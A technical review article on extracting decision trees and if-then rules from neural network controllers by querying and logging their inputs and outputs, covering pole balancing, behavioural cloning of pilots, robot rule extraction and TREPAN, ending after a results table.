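# Extracting Decision Trees and Rules from Neural Network Controllers by Observing Their Inputs and Outputs

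## Controllers, decision trees and black-box rule extraction

A controller is a system that repeatedly turns sensor readings into actions. Examples include thermostats and the software that steers a mobile robot or fires a satellite's thrusters. Many controllers are now neural networks, which are large arrays of simple arithmetic units whose settings are determined by training instead of by an engineer. Such a network can do its job very well even though nobody, including the people who trained it, can state the rule by which it picks its actions.

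Black-box rule extraction approximates a neural network controller with a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, without examining the network's internals. An engineer gives the network many sensor readings, records the action it outputs for each, and trains the tree or rules to produce the same actions. The original network is called the teacher network, and the copy is called the rule model. People can read the rule model, run it, or prove things about it. It is harder to determine how much of what they learn applies to the teacher network, because the rule model is a separate object that gives similar answers.

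### From sensor readings to actions

The standard toy problem in this area is pole balancing. A hinge joins a rigid pole to a cart on a short track, and at every moment the controller must push the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole up and the cart on the track. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller is a function that takes this state and returns an action, which is a push left or right. A controller is reactive if its output depends only on the current readings.

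In reinforcement learning, a program finds such a function by trial and error. A simulator gives a reward after each step, such as 1 point for every step the pole stays up. The total reward over a run is called the return. Many algorithms also need to estimate how good each action is in each state. They use the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual. Suppose Q is 190 for "left" in some state. A copy of the controller that picks "right" there once lowers the expected return by 150 points if Q for "right" is 40, but by only 1 point if it is 189.

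A neural network can represent either function. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A small network for pole balancing, with two layers of 64 units between input and output, has 4,610 of these weights and constants, called parameters. All of them can be inspected, but reading them gives little insight into how the network produced an output. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed combinations of networks and trees, attribute this to training, which spreads the network's knowledge over its parameters.

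### How a tree works, and how a program grows one

A decision tree computes the same kind of function in a form that people can follow. Here is a tiny one for the pole. Positive numbers mean "to the right". Angles are in degrees and angular velocities in degrees per second.

```
angular velocity > 5: push right
angular velocity <= 5:
|  angle <= 0: push left
|  angle > 0:
|  |  angular velocity <= -5: push left
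|  |  angular velocity > -5: push right
```

Suppose the pole leans 3 degrees to the right and swings back to the left at 2 degrees per second. The first test fails, the angle is above 0, the angular velocity is above −5, and the tree returns "push right". Every path from the top to an end point (a leaf) is an if-then rule, so this tree has four rules. The rule used here is "if the angular velocity is between −5 and 5 and the angle is above 0, push right". Each test is an axis-aligned split because it compares one input with one threshold.

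C4.5 and CART, the two standard tree learners, grow decision trees from records of states and actions. They start with all the records in one group and look for the test that best separates them by action. CART measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which for two actions is 1 − (p² + q²), where p and q are the shares of "left" and "right". The impurity is 0 when a group contains only one action and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two are evenly mixed.

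For example, a set of ten recorded states, five labelled "left" and five "right", has an impurity of 0.5. The test "angular velocity > 5" is true for four states, all "right", so their impurity is 0. The other six are five "left" and one "right", with impurity 1 − (25/36 + 1/36) = 0.278. Weighted by group size, the impurity after the split is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167, a reduction of 0.333. The test "angle > 0" is true for three "right" states and one "left" (impurity 0.375) and false for two "right" and four "left" (0.444). Its weighted impurity is 0.417, a reduction of 0.083, so the angular velocity test goes at the top of the tree. C4.5 measures disorder by entropy instead and chooses the same test here, with a gain of 0.61 bits for angular velocity and 0.12 for angle.

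The program then repeats the search inside each mixed group. Suppose the pole leans right in only two of the six remaining records, the single "right" and one of the "lefts". Splitting on the angle isolates those two, and one more test separates them, but almost any test would separate two records. Li and colleagues point out that the lower parts of a tree are fitted to only a small fraction of the data and tend to overfit, meaning that they reproduce accidents of the sample. Tree learners therefore prune the tree by cutting off branches that too few records support.

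The program builds the tree by reducing disorder in the records it has, and it does not check whether the finished tree can balance a pole. Regions of the state space without records have no influence on the tree. The source of the records therefore matters at least as much as the choice of learner.

### Ways of getting rules out of a network

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks well before anyone seriously applied the idea to learned controllers. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some means of explaining their outputs. They sorted the existing methods into a taxonomy that the field still uses, based on five criteria: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to extract them, how easily a method transfers to other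 kinds of network, and translucency, which is how much a method uses the network's internal structure. Most later surveys sort methods by translucency.

Decompositional methods derive rules for each internal unit from its weights, then chain those rules together from input to output. Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, with weights 3, 2 and 1, and switches on when the weights of its "yes" inputs add up to more than 4. A and B together give 5, while A and C give 4 and B and C give 3, so the rule is "if A and B, then on". As *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) explains, the SUBSET algorithm searches for such combinations, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the algorithm needs units that are close to fully on or fully off.

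Black-box extraction, which the older literature calls pedagogical, ignores the network's weights. It treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem, using the network's outputs as labels to learn the function the network computes. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents the best-known early example, TREPAN, which grows a tree by querying the network. Black-box methods work on any architecture, even when the network's owner keeps the weights secret.

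Mixed methods, called "eclectic" in the taxonomy, use some of both. Al Iqbal's own algorithm trains a separate small tree to imitate each unit, then substitutes the rules for earlier units into those for later ones until only the original inputs remain. Al Iqbal concedes that the raw result would be as incomprehensible as the network, so a logic-simplification program must then simplify it.

Al Iqbal also objects that the black-box approach trains a tree on a network that makes mistakes of its own, when one could train the tree directly on the network's training data. This is a fair objection for a classifier, at least if one only wants a good tree. It has less force for a controller that learned by trial and error, because no table of correct actions ever existed and only the network can supply labels. It also doesn't apply if one wants to know what this particular network does, including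 its mistakes.

The taxonomy comes from work on supervised learning, where a network labels separate examples and its answer to one does not affect the next. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on extraction, all of them on supervised learning, and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks. A controller, by contrast, works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next state it faces. A copy that chooses one wrong action can therefore reach states for which nobody recorded the network's answer.

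### Proving a rule with validity intervals

A black-box method can only establish that a rule agrees with the network on the inputs that were tested. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses access to the network's weights to check rules more thoroughly. Its method, validity interval analysis, takes a proposed rule such as "if the inputs lie in this box, the output is SAFE" and tries to prove it for every point in the box.

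The procedure works by contradiction. It assigns each unit an interval that its activation must lie in. The input intervals describe the box, and the output interval describes the opposite of the rule's conclusion, here UNSAFE. A forward pass then tightens the intervals, using linear programming (a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints) to compute how high and how low each unit's activation can go, given the intervals of the units that feed it. A backward pass tightens the intervals of the earlier units in the same way, given those of the later ones. Neither pass can widen an interval. If the intervals end up contradicting each other, no input in the box leads to UNSAFE, so the rule holds.

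To generate rules, Thrun started from a single input, for which the proof is trivial, and gradually enlarged the box for as long as the proof held. He tested this on a five-jointed Mitsubishi robot arm on a table. A network with five hidden units learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, and a configuration counted as safe if the tip was not below the table top. Starting from one configuration, the method produced the rule that the arm is safe whenever the second joint angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3. This rule kept only two of the ten original bounds and covered 17.1% of all joint configurations.

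The rest of the space was much harder to cover. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of it, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered only 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so the boxes have to shrink as they approach it, and no finite number of them fills the space. The method can also miss true rules because it handles each layer of weights separately and so tightens the intervals too cautiously. Thrun doubted that compact rules exist for every network: "Neural networks are their own best description".

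Al Iqbal classifies validity interval analysis as pedagogical, presumably because its rules map inputs directly to outputs. But the method needs the network's weights at every step, so it is not black-box extraction if that means using only inputs and outputs. The arm network was not a controller either, since it predicted positions and did not choose actions. Still, Thrun suggested a combination that suits controllers well, in which a tree learner proposes rules and validity interval analysis checks them against the network.

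### Copying pilots and pole balancers

Much of the early work on fitting trees to controllers used human controllers. Skilled operators often cannot explain their skills, so Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and their colleagues recorded them at work and fitted decision trees to the logs, a method they called behavioural cloning. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, dates the first demonstration to a 1990 study of pole balancing by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie.

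The best-known case is *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992). Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times through the same plan, from take-off through two turns to landing. The simulator logged about 90,000 control actions, each with the state of the aircraft shortly before it, to allow for human reaction time. The researchers divided the flights into seven stages and used C4.5 to grow one tree per stage for each of four controls. They did this separately for each pilot because people fly the same plan in different ways. They then used the trees to control the simulator, pruning harder and harder until a tree could no longer fly the plane, and kept the smallest one that could. The rule in one take-off tree was to level off if the nose was more than 4 degrees up, and otherwise to pull back on the stick once the plane was moving.

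The clones often flew more smoothly than the pilots, which researchers call the clean-up effect. The explanation goes back to a 1969 experiment by Chambers and Michie, recounted in Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*. A person responds to the same situation differently on different occasions, and some of those responses are slips. A program that stores the most common response for each situation leaves the slips out. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, measured the effect in level left turns in a simulated F-16. On the test flights, the human pilot strayed from the target climb rate by an average of 194 feet per minute, and the C4.5 clone by 94. The clone also held the bank angle better (0.5 degrees off against 0.71) but held altitude worse (34 feet off against 21).

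*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the rule sets as often large and hard to understand, and the clones as prone to complete failure in situations the recordings did not cover. A good pilot in calm air rarely gets into trouble, so the log contains few examples of recovery. Sammut reports that Arentz later produced more robust clones by adding random disturbances, such as turbulence, to the simulator while the human flew.

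Fitting a tree to a trained program is slightly older than the 1990 study of human pole balancing. BOXES, which Michie and Chambers published in 1968, divides the four-dimensional state space of the pole and cart into boxes and learns by trial and error whether to push left or right in each. Camacho and Brazdil report that Sammut (1988) applied a decision tree learner to BOXES after training to extract its strategy, in *Experimental Results from an Evaluation of Algorithms*. BOXES is a lookup table and not a neural network, but the method is otherwise the same as for networks, fitting a readable controller to an opaque one after training.

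Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, give the general form of the rules that came out of the BOXES work. The controller checks the pole's angular velocity first, then its angle, then the cart's velocity, then the cart's position, and pushes accordingly. Another researcher had derived rules with the same logical structure from the equations of motion, which BOXES did not have. A trained BOXES controller was usually expert in only a small part of the state space, so the researchers had to pool the results of many training runs before a general strategy appeared.

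They then rewrote the rules by hand for a simulated satellite whose equations they could not see. The first version took 8,700 seconds to bring the satellite under control and used 11.2 units of propellant. Because they could read the rules, they saw that checking the axes one after another was carried over from the pole task, and that running the thrusters only fully on or fully off wasted propellant. After two rounds of changes, the controller took 5,290 seconds and used 1.66 units.

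### Agreement, success and readability

In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) distinguish how well people can understand a model, how accurate it is, and how well it imitates the black box. A rule model can have one of these qualities without the others. For a controller, accuracy becomes success at the task, measured by the return that the rule model earns when it runs by itself in the closed loop. Imitation becomes fidelity, roughly the share of states in which the rule model and the teacher network choose the same action. Readability is the hardest to measure. Most researchers count leaves or rules and hope that the count reflects how well people can follow the model.

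Michie describes a decision tree that imitated an expert's strategy but scored badly. In one version of pole balancing, the main score was how often the player carried the cart across the middle of the track. A tree trained on an expert's play kept the cart near the middle, as the expert did, and balanced the pole more steadily than the expert. But the expert's small wobbles and corrections had been carrying the cart back and forth across the middle, and the tree had eliminated them.

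The clean-up effect can be a drawback when the original is a network that somebody wants to understand. Pruning away a pilot's slips helps an engineer who needs a good autopilot. But when an engineer needs to know when a network will do something strange, pruning may remove exactly those cases, leaving a tree that flies better than the network but is less informative about its strange behavior.

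## Rules extracted from a five-sensor robot

The simplest black-box extraction method is to run the controller, log what it senses and does, and fit a tree to the log. Ledezma, Berlanga and Aler did this with a simulated robot in *Automatic Symbolic Modelling of Co-evolutionarily Learned Robot Skills* (2001). Their teacher network is small enough that we can work out a good deal about it from its equation alone, then check whether the extracted rules match.

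### The robot and its one variable wheel

The robot has to reach a target on a flat surface without hitting the obstacles in between. It has two wheels and five sensors. Ledezma, Fernández and Aler (2003), in *From Continuous Behaviour to Discrete Knowledge*, list the sensors in a follow-up: three measure how close obstacles are, one measures the distance to the target, and one measures the angle to it. The network computes the speed v of a wheel as

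v = f(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅)

where s₁ to s₅ are the sensor readings, w₁ to w₅ are the weights, and f is a function that keeps the speed within its limits. There are no hidden units, so this is about as small as a neural network can be.

An evolution strategy found the weights. It represents each candidate controller as ten weights and ten variances, which set how much each weight mutates. It tests the candidates and derives new ones from those that drive well. The "co-evolution" in the title means that the training environments evolve alongside the controllers, in a kind of arms race.

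The researchers picked one of the resulting controllers that always runs the first wheel at full speed and varies only the second. When the second wheel also runs at full speed, the robot drives straight. When it slows down, the robot curves towards that side, and when it runs backwards, the robot turns sharply. The robot can't turn the other way. Five weights and f therefore describe the controller completely.

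### Turning a log into a classification problem

While the robot drives, the program logs the five sensor readings and the wheel speed at every instant. Each log entry becomes one example, with the readings as the attributes a tree can test and the speed as the class it has to predict. C4.5 can only predict categories, so the researchers sorted the speeds into five bands by hand.

| Examples | Band | Speed of the second wheel |
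|---|---|---|
| 46 | high | above 0.5 |
| 36 | middle-high | from 0.01 up to 0.5 |
| 1 | null | exactly 0 |
| 26 | middle-slow | between −0.5 and 0 |
| 54 | slow | −0.5 or lower |

The names are a bit misleading, since "slow" presumably means the wheel runs backwards at half speed or more. The counts add up to 163, but the paper gives the total as 165, and its rules also cover 165 examples. The discrepancy is too small to matter for the results.

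Ledezma and colleagues scored the models by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. The decision tree chose the same band as the network in 86.66% of cases, and a rule list from the same family of algorithms did so in 88.48%. With 165 examples, that is 143 and 146 matches, a difference of only three. Always guessing "slow", the most common band, would match the network in about 33% of cases, so the models clearly learned something from the sensors.

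### One reading, step by step

The published rules form an ordered list, and the first rule whose conditions hold sets the speed. The table below lists them with rounded thresholds and without one redundant condition in the first rule. The last column gives the number of examples each rule covers.

```
 1. s4 > 0.363                                           slow         30
 2. s1 > 0.187, s2 <= 0.453                              slow         21
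 3. s4 <= -0.425, s3 <= 0.160, s1 <= 0.053, s2 <= 0.280  high         43
 4. s4 > -0.047, s3 <= 0.027                             middle-slow  16
 5. s4 <= 0.060, s3 <= 0.507, s2 <= 0.293, s5 > 0.059    middle-high  28
 6. s4 <= 0.060, s3 > 0.413                              middle-slow   8
 7. s4 <= 0.060, s1 <= 0.053, s2 <= 0.293                middle-high   6
 8. s3 <= 0.027, s1 > 0.053                              middle-slow   4
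 9. s3 > 0.027                                           slow          4
10. s5 <= 0.786                                          high          3
11. otherwise                                            null          2
```

Suppose the readings are s₁ = 0, s₂ = 0.1, s₃ = 0.1, s₄ = −0.2 and s₅ = 0.1. Rule 1 fails because s₄ is not above 0.363, and rule 2 fails because s₁ is 0. Rule 3 requires s₄ to be at most −0.425, and rule 4 requires it to be above −0.047, so both fail. All four conditions of rule 5 hold, so the wheel speed is "middle-high", between 0.01 and 0.5.

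Someone who knows the robot can learn a fair amount from these rules. Only sensor 4 has thresholds below zero, so it probably measures the angle to the target, with the sign showing which side the target is on. If so, rule 1 makes the robot turn hard when the target is well off to the side it can turn towards, and rule 3 makes it drive roughly straight when the target is well off to the other side and no obstacle is near. Rule 2 makes it turn hard when the first obstacle sensor gives a high reading.

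The later rules are harder to interpret. Rule 9 applies only to the few readings that the first eight rules don't cover. Read alone, it would wrongly suggest that the network runs the wheel backwards whenever sensor 3 exceeds 0.027. Rules 6 to 11 cover only 27 examples in total. The list gets 4 of the 165 examples it came from wrong, but the cross-validated lists got 19 wrong, so some of the list's detail is probably an accident of the sample.

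### Seventeen formulas for one equation

The researchers also used the M5 algorithm to fit a model tree, whose leaves hold linear formulas instead of fixed classes, so it needs no speed bands. On 976 examples, its predictions matched the network's speeds very closely, with a correlation of 0.995 and an average error of 0.034 on a scale from −1 to 1. This result can't be compared directly with C4.5's, because a correlation is not a share of correct answers and M5 had about six times as much data.

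The model tree uses 17 formulas, which is odd because the network is a single short equation with five weights. The reason is probably f. The speed is a linear function of the sensor readings while their weighted sum stays within the speed limits, and constant beyond them. If f simply cuts the sum off at −1 and 1, three formulas would describe the network exactly.

But the borders between the three pieces depend on all five sensors at once, and a tree can only split on one sensor at a time, so it approximates each slanted border with a staircase of boxes. A box that straddles a border gets a single formula that compromises between the pieces on either side. If f is a smooth curve that levels off gradually, the tree needs even more pieces.

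The published formulas fit this explanation. Four of them, with the numbers rounded, are below.

| Formula | Where it applies | Constant | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | s₁ ≤ 0.033, s₃ ≤ 0.233, s₄ from −0.453 to −0.161 | −0.004 | −0.09 | 0.02 | −1.22 | −1.20 | −0.45 |
| 14 | s₁ ≤ 0.193, s₄ from −0.161 to 0.134 | −0.031 | −2.87 | 0.09 | −1.14 | −1.13 | −0.33 |
| 15 | s₁ ≤ 0.193, s₄ from 0.134 to 0.711 | −0.044 | −2.25 | 0.09 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −0.33 |
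| 17 | s₁ > 0.193, s₄ > −0.161 | −0.839 | −0.13 | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.14 | none |

Formulas 8, 14 and 15 give sensors 3 and 4 nearly the same coefficients, between −1.1 and −1.2, so the three formulas look like pieces of one plane. Formula 17 is almost flat, as one would expect where the speed is close to its lower limit.

Sensor 1 has a coefficient of −0.09 in formula 8 and −2.87 in formula 14. The network has only one weight for this sensor, and f can't explain the difference, since it would shrink the other coefficients in formula 8 too. The coefficients probably differ because formula 8 covers only readings where sensor 1 is close to zero, so the data there contain almost no information about its effect. All nine formulas for that region have the same small coefficient. Someone reading only those nine would conclude that this obstacle sensor barely matters, when it probably has the largest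 weight of the five.

The number of rules is a poor measure of a network's complexity because it depends heavily on how well the rule language suits the function the network computes. Someone who knew the form of this network could recover all five weights from five suitable log entries by solving five linear equations, provided f leaves speeds inside the limits unchanged. M5 isn't given that form, so it needs 17 formulas to approximate the function.

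The two rule models also disagree sometimes. For the reading worked through above, formula 8 gives a speed of 0.07, which is in the "middle-high" band that the rule list predicts. If sensor 5 rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the other sensors stay the same, the rule list still gives "middle-high", because rule 5 only tests whether sensor 5 is above 0.059. The formula gives −0.11, which means the wheel runs backwards. The paper doesn't print the network's weights, so readers can't check which model is right from the paper alone, but the formula is more likely to be right because the speed also falls as sensor 5 rises in the neighbouring formulas.

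### What the log leaves out

The cross-validation scores may overstate accuracy on new runs. According to the 2003 follow-up, the 976 examples came from six runs, or about 163 consecutive log entries per run. A robot moves only a little between entries, so neighbouring entries can be nearly identical. If the examples were split into ten parts at random, as is usual, most test examples had a near-copy among the examples used for fitting, and a model that merely memorised the log could score well. Fitting to five runs and testing on the sixth would have been a harder and more informative test.

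The scores also come only from states the network reached, because the rules in this paper never drove the robot. In a companion workshop paper, *Extracting Knowledge from Reactive Robot Behaviour* (Ledezma, Berlanga and Aler, 2001), the group ran a closed-loop test in which both the C4.5 model and the M5 model controlled the simulated robot directly.

In 2003, Ledezma and colleagues replaced the hand-made speed bands with automatic ones, using a clustering method called the generalized Lloyd algorithm. It assigns each logged speed to the nearest of a few representative speeds, moves each representative to the average of its group, and repeats until little changes. They made rule sets with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 speeds, and one with 11 speeds chosen by eye. Each rule set then controlled the robot in 50 trials from different starting points.

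| Number of speeds | Agreement with the network | Driving, compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.9% | worse |
| 4 | 97.3% | worse |
| 8 | 93.3% | very similar |
| 11 (by hand) | 89.9% | similar |
| 16 | 88.8% | very similar |
| 32 | 81.8% | similar distance, much more time |
| 64 | 70.5% | worse |

The rule set that agreed most often with the network drove the robot poorly. With only two speeds available, C4.5 can nearly always pick the one closer to the network's choice, but the robot lurches between them where the network would have used a speed in between. The agreement score doesn't measure that loss because the researchers rounded the network's speeds to the same two values before comparing. With 64 speeds the rounding error is tiny, but there are only about 15 examples per speed to learn from. The best number of speeds is between these extremes, and the researchers could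 not have found it from the agreement score alone.

The driving measures can also be misleading. With 32 speeds, the average distance looked fine because the robot sometimes got stuck and so didn't travel far. The problem showed up only in the average time.

### Predicting an opponent

The Madrid group was interested in modelling opponents as well as explaining networks. A robot with a model of its opponent can predict the opponent's next move, and the same method works for any reactive program whose inputs and outputs one can log. The group tried this in RoboCup, a robot football competition with a league for simulated players.

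Ledezma, Aler and colleagues (*Predicting Opponent Actions in the RoboSoccer*, 2002) logged a player from TsinghuaAeolus, the 2001 champion team, as it played alone on the field. They first used a single classifier to predict the action together with its strength or direction, a choice among 51 combinations. It was right 45% of the time with 291 examples, and only 56% with about nine times as much data.

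Splitting the problem worked better. C4.5 predicted the next action (view, dash, kick or turn) with 72.74% accuracy, and separate M5 trees predicted each number that set an action's power or direction. The correlations were high for dash power (0.94) and kick power (0.83), but mediocre for turn angle (0.52) and kick direction (0.58).

A player in a real match has no access to its opponent's log, so it has to infer the opponent's actions from what it can see, such as the ball suddenly moving away. Ledezma, Aler and colleagues, in *OMBO* (2009), therefore trained one classifier to label a goalkeeper's actions from a striker's point of view, and a second to predict the next label. The second was right 81.13% of the time for one team's goalkeeper and 85.39% for another's.

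These figures are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the most common action would have given 79% and 73%. For the first goalkeeper, the labelling classifier was slightly less accurate (70.81%) than that guess (72%), although it recognised some of the rarer actions. Since the second classifier learned from those labels, its score measures agreement with the labels, not with what the goalkeeper did.

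Strikers that used the model scored more goals. Out of every 30 chances against the weaker goalkeeper, a striker without the model averaged 4.65 goals, and one with the model and a hand-written shooting rule averaged 5.88. Against the stronger goalkeeper, the averages were 0.38 and 2.34. Some of the gain may come from shooting at closer range, because the striker without the model always shot from 25 metres, while the other could carry the ball as close as 15 metres if it predicted that the goalkeeper would stay put. A striker that moved closer without making predictions would have been a useful comparison.

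A separate test gives some evidence that the predictions carried information. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise promising shots against the weaker goalkeeper, and its accuracy rose from 63.49% to 68.06% when it could use the predictions. However, this comparison has a version of the near-duplicate problem. To balance the data, the researchers included each successful shot four times, so copies of the same shot could appear in both the training and test sets during cross-validation.

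### Rules that drive a real robot, and rules extracted from rules

Unlike the earlier work, which was all done in simulation, den Boef (2004), in *Autonomous Robotic Reactive Behavior*, ran extracted rules on a physical robot, the Khepera, which is a miniature two-wheeled robot with proximity sensors. The task was to follow a wall at a constant distance. A person first drove the robot by hand, and a network learned from the recording. Den Boef then logged the network as it drove and extracted rules from that log, so the rules imitated a network that had itself learned to imitate a person.

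The extraction differed from the Madrid method. A statistical procedure called Chi2 first divided each sensor's range into intervals and merged neighbouring intervals whose examples had similar actions. It dropped a sensor if all its intervals merged. A genetic algorithm then evolved complete rule sets, favouring those whose wheel speeds were closest to the network's, with a small penalty for extra conditions. When several rules applied at once, the robot used the average of their speeds.

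Den Boef tried this on three networks. The largest had 18 hidden units and received the current sensor readings and the two previous sets, for 24 inputs. The second had 10 hidden units and 16 inputs, and the smallest had 5 hidden units and only the 8 current readings. No rule set from either of the two larger networks could steer the robot around the course in both directions.

The rules had access to the same past readings as the networks, so hidden memory did not cause the problem. Den Boef attributes it to the enormous number of possible rule sets. That is plausible, but the smallest network also had an easier task, since it only had to drive clockwise, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

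Rules from the smallest network did work. With up to 7 rules the robot failed to complete a lap, but with 9 it completed one with an average error of 3.01 centimetres from the desired distance. With 12 rules the average error was 1.25 centimetres, against 1.27 for the network itself. Adding more rules did not reliably reduce the error, which was 1.85 centimetres with 30 rules and 1.14 with 40.

The 12 rules drive the robot well, but the averaging makes them awkward to read, because reading one rule at a time is not enough to work out what the robot will do. Two of the rules have the same single condition, that sensor 3 reads at least 638 on a scale up to 1,023. One sets the left and right wheels to 7 and −8, and the other sets them to 9 and −5. Their average is 8 and −6.5, and any other rule that applies at the same moment shifts the result again.

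Den Boef then let the 12 rules drive the robot, logged them as if they were a network, and extracted 12 rules from that log. More studies of extraction could copy this test, which is a good one because the correct answer is known and has a form that the method can produce. A perfect method with enough data would return the original rules.

The method did not recover the 12 rules that made up the controller. Some of the new rules were close to the old ones. For instance, both sets turn the robot sharply right when sensor 3 gives a high reading, with thresholds of 638 in the original and 625 or 648 in the copy. Others had no clear counterpart, and the new rules did not use one of the sensors that the original rules used. The average error rose to 1.98 centimetres, mostly because the robot did badly along one wall. Since the method failed this test, one should not put much weight on the exact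 conditions it extracts from a network.

The data may be part of the problem. Den Boef logged the largest network only during normal driving, so the recording contained no case in which walls surrounded the robot on all sides. He acknowledges that the network probably contains faulty rules for such cases, which the log would not capture, and that a safety-critical application might need those rules to be extracted.

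Researchers in Japan ran into similar difficulties at about the same time. A project from 2002 and 2003, described in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, evolved networks for Khepera robots to approach a light or avoid obstacles, and then extracted rules from them. The researchers planned to reuse the good rules to speed up the evolution of other controllers, but the rules were often too complex to understand. In *Generation of good training data for extracting DTs from evolved NN robot controllers*, Sakamoto, Takeda and Zhao (2003) concentrated on the training examples instead of the tree learner. They wanted a training set that yields the tree most consistent with the network, and they tested several simple ways of generating one.

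## Asking the network for examples

A log covers only what happened during recording, but a trained network returns an action for any set of sensor readings, including ones no robot has ever produced. With a reactive controller, this takes a fraction of a second, and the robot doesn't have to move. A query is an input given to the network in order to record its output.

Queries make up for the shortage of data in the lower parts of a tree. With 1,000 log entries and tests that split the examples evenly, about 31 examples reach each node after five tests, and about one after ten. A program that can query the network can generate more inputs that would reach the same node and use the network's outputs as their labels.

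Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, works this way. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) refined it and tested it on more problems, including a controller.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN starts with the network's training data and replaces every label with the network's output. If a patient had heart disease but the network outputs "healthy", TREPAN labels the example "healthy", because the tree should reproduce the network's mistakes too. A log of a controller's actions needs no relabeling, because the actions are already the network's outputs.

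Next, TREPAN generates extra inputs for particular nodes. For each node it keeps a list of the tests on the path from the top of the tree, and an invented input has to satisfy all of them. For the node in the pole-balancing tree where the angular velocity is at most 5 and the angle is above 0, TREPAN draws an angular velocity from the recorded values up to 5, an angle from the recorded values above 0, and the cart's position and velocity from all the values recorded for each. For continuous readings it uses a smoothed version of the recorded values, which amounts to picking one at random and adding a little noise. In the 1995 experiments it used at least 1,000 examples, real and invented together, to choose each test. Craven raised this to 10,000 in 1996.

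The tests can be more complicated than axis-aligned splits. An m-of-n test lists n conditions and is true if at least m of them hold. For example, a robot might turn if at least two of these are true: the front sensor reads above 0.5, the left sensor reads above 0.5, and the target is to the right. An ordinary tree needs five tests to express this rule. The format suits neural networks because a unit adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, and counting conditions is a crude version of that.

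To find an m-of-n test, TREPAN picks the best single condition and then tries adding others. Each addition can keep m the same, which makes the test easier to satisfy, or raise m by one, which makes it harder. For example, adding B to condition A gives "A or B" if m stays at 1 and "A and B" if m rises to 2. TREPAN keeps additions that better separate the network's answers.

These tests make it harder to draw inputs correctly. If a path requires one of two conditions to hold, TREPAN picks one at random, favouring the more likely one, makes it true, and draws the rest of the input as usual. In Craven's example, the conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. Both hold in 40% of the inputs TREPAN draws, compared with 25% of independent draws that satisfy at least one condition. This bias is probably minor compared with the sampling problem discussed below.

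Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node offers the largest possible gain in fidelity, which it scores as

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those for which the tree's current answer matches the network's. A node that receives 40% of inputs with 95% fidelity scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. One that receives 10% with 70% fidelity scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. This lets the user stop at any size and still have a reasonable tree. When Craven compared it with growing the tree one level at a time, the fidelity was about the same, so the main benefit is finer control over size.

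The score treats all disagreements as equally bad, which is a weakness when the network is a controller. An emergency that makes up 0.1% of inputs scores only 0.0005 even if the tree gets half of those inputs wrong. If the number of tests is capped, TREPAN might reach the cap before it refines that part of the tree.

### When a node is finished

A node becomes a leaf when the network almost certainly gives the same answer for nearly every input that reaches it. A simplified calculation shows how many queries this takes. Suppose the network answers "left" for exactly 95% of the inputs at a node. The probability that n random inputs from the node all get "left" is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. So if 59 random inputs all get the same answer, one can be 95% confident that the network gives that answer for at least 95% of the inputs at the node.

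Craven approximates the number of inputs needed as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the tolerated share of other answers and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With ε = 0.05, this gives 52 inputs, which is slightly too few because 52 matching answers give only about 93% confidence.

A tolerance of 5% is loose for a controller. If the network brakes hard in 1% of the states at a node, 59 random inputs will miss all of those states 55% of the time, and the leaf will then omit the braking. More queries take little extra work, since the 1996 version already labels at least 10,000 inputs at each node. If all the labels agree, other answers make up at most about 0.03% of the node, again with 95% confidence. But these percentages describe the inputs that TREPAN draws, and a robot may meet quite different ones.

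### Results on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four classification tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. None of these tasks involves control. They limited each tree to 15 internal nodes, or tests. All figures below are percentages measured on examples held back for testing.

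| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

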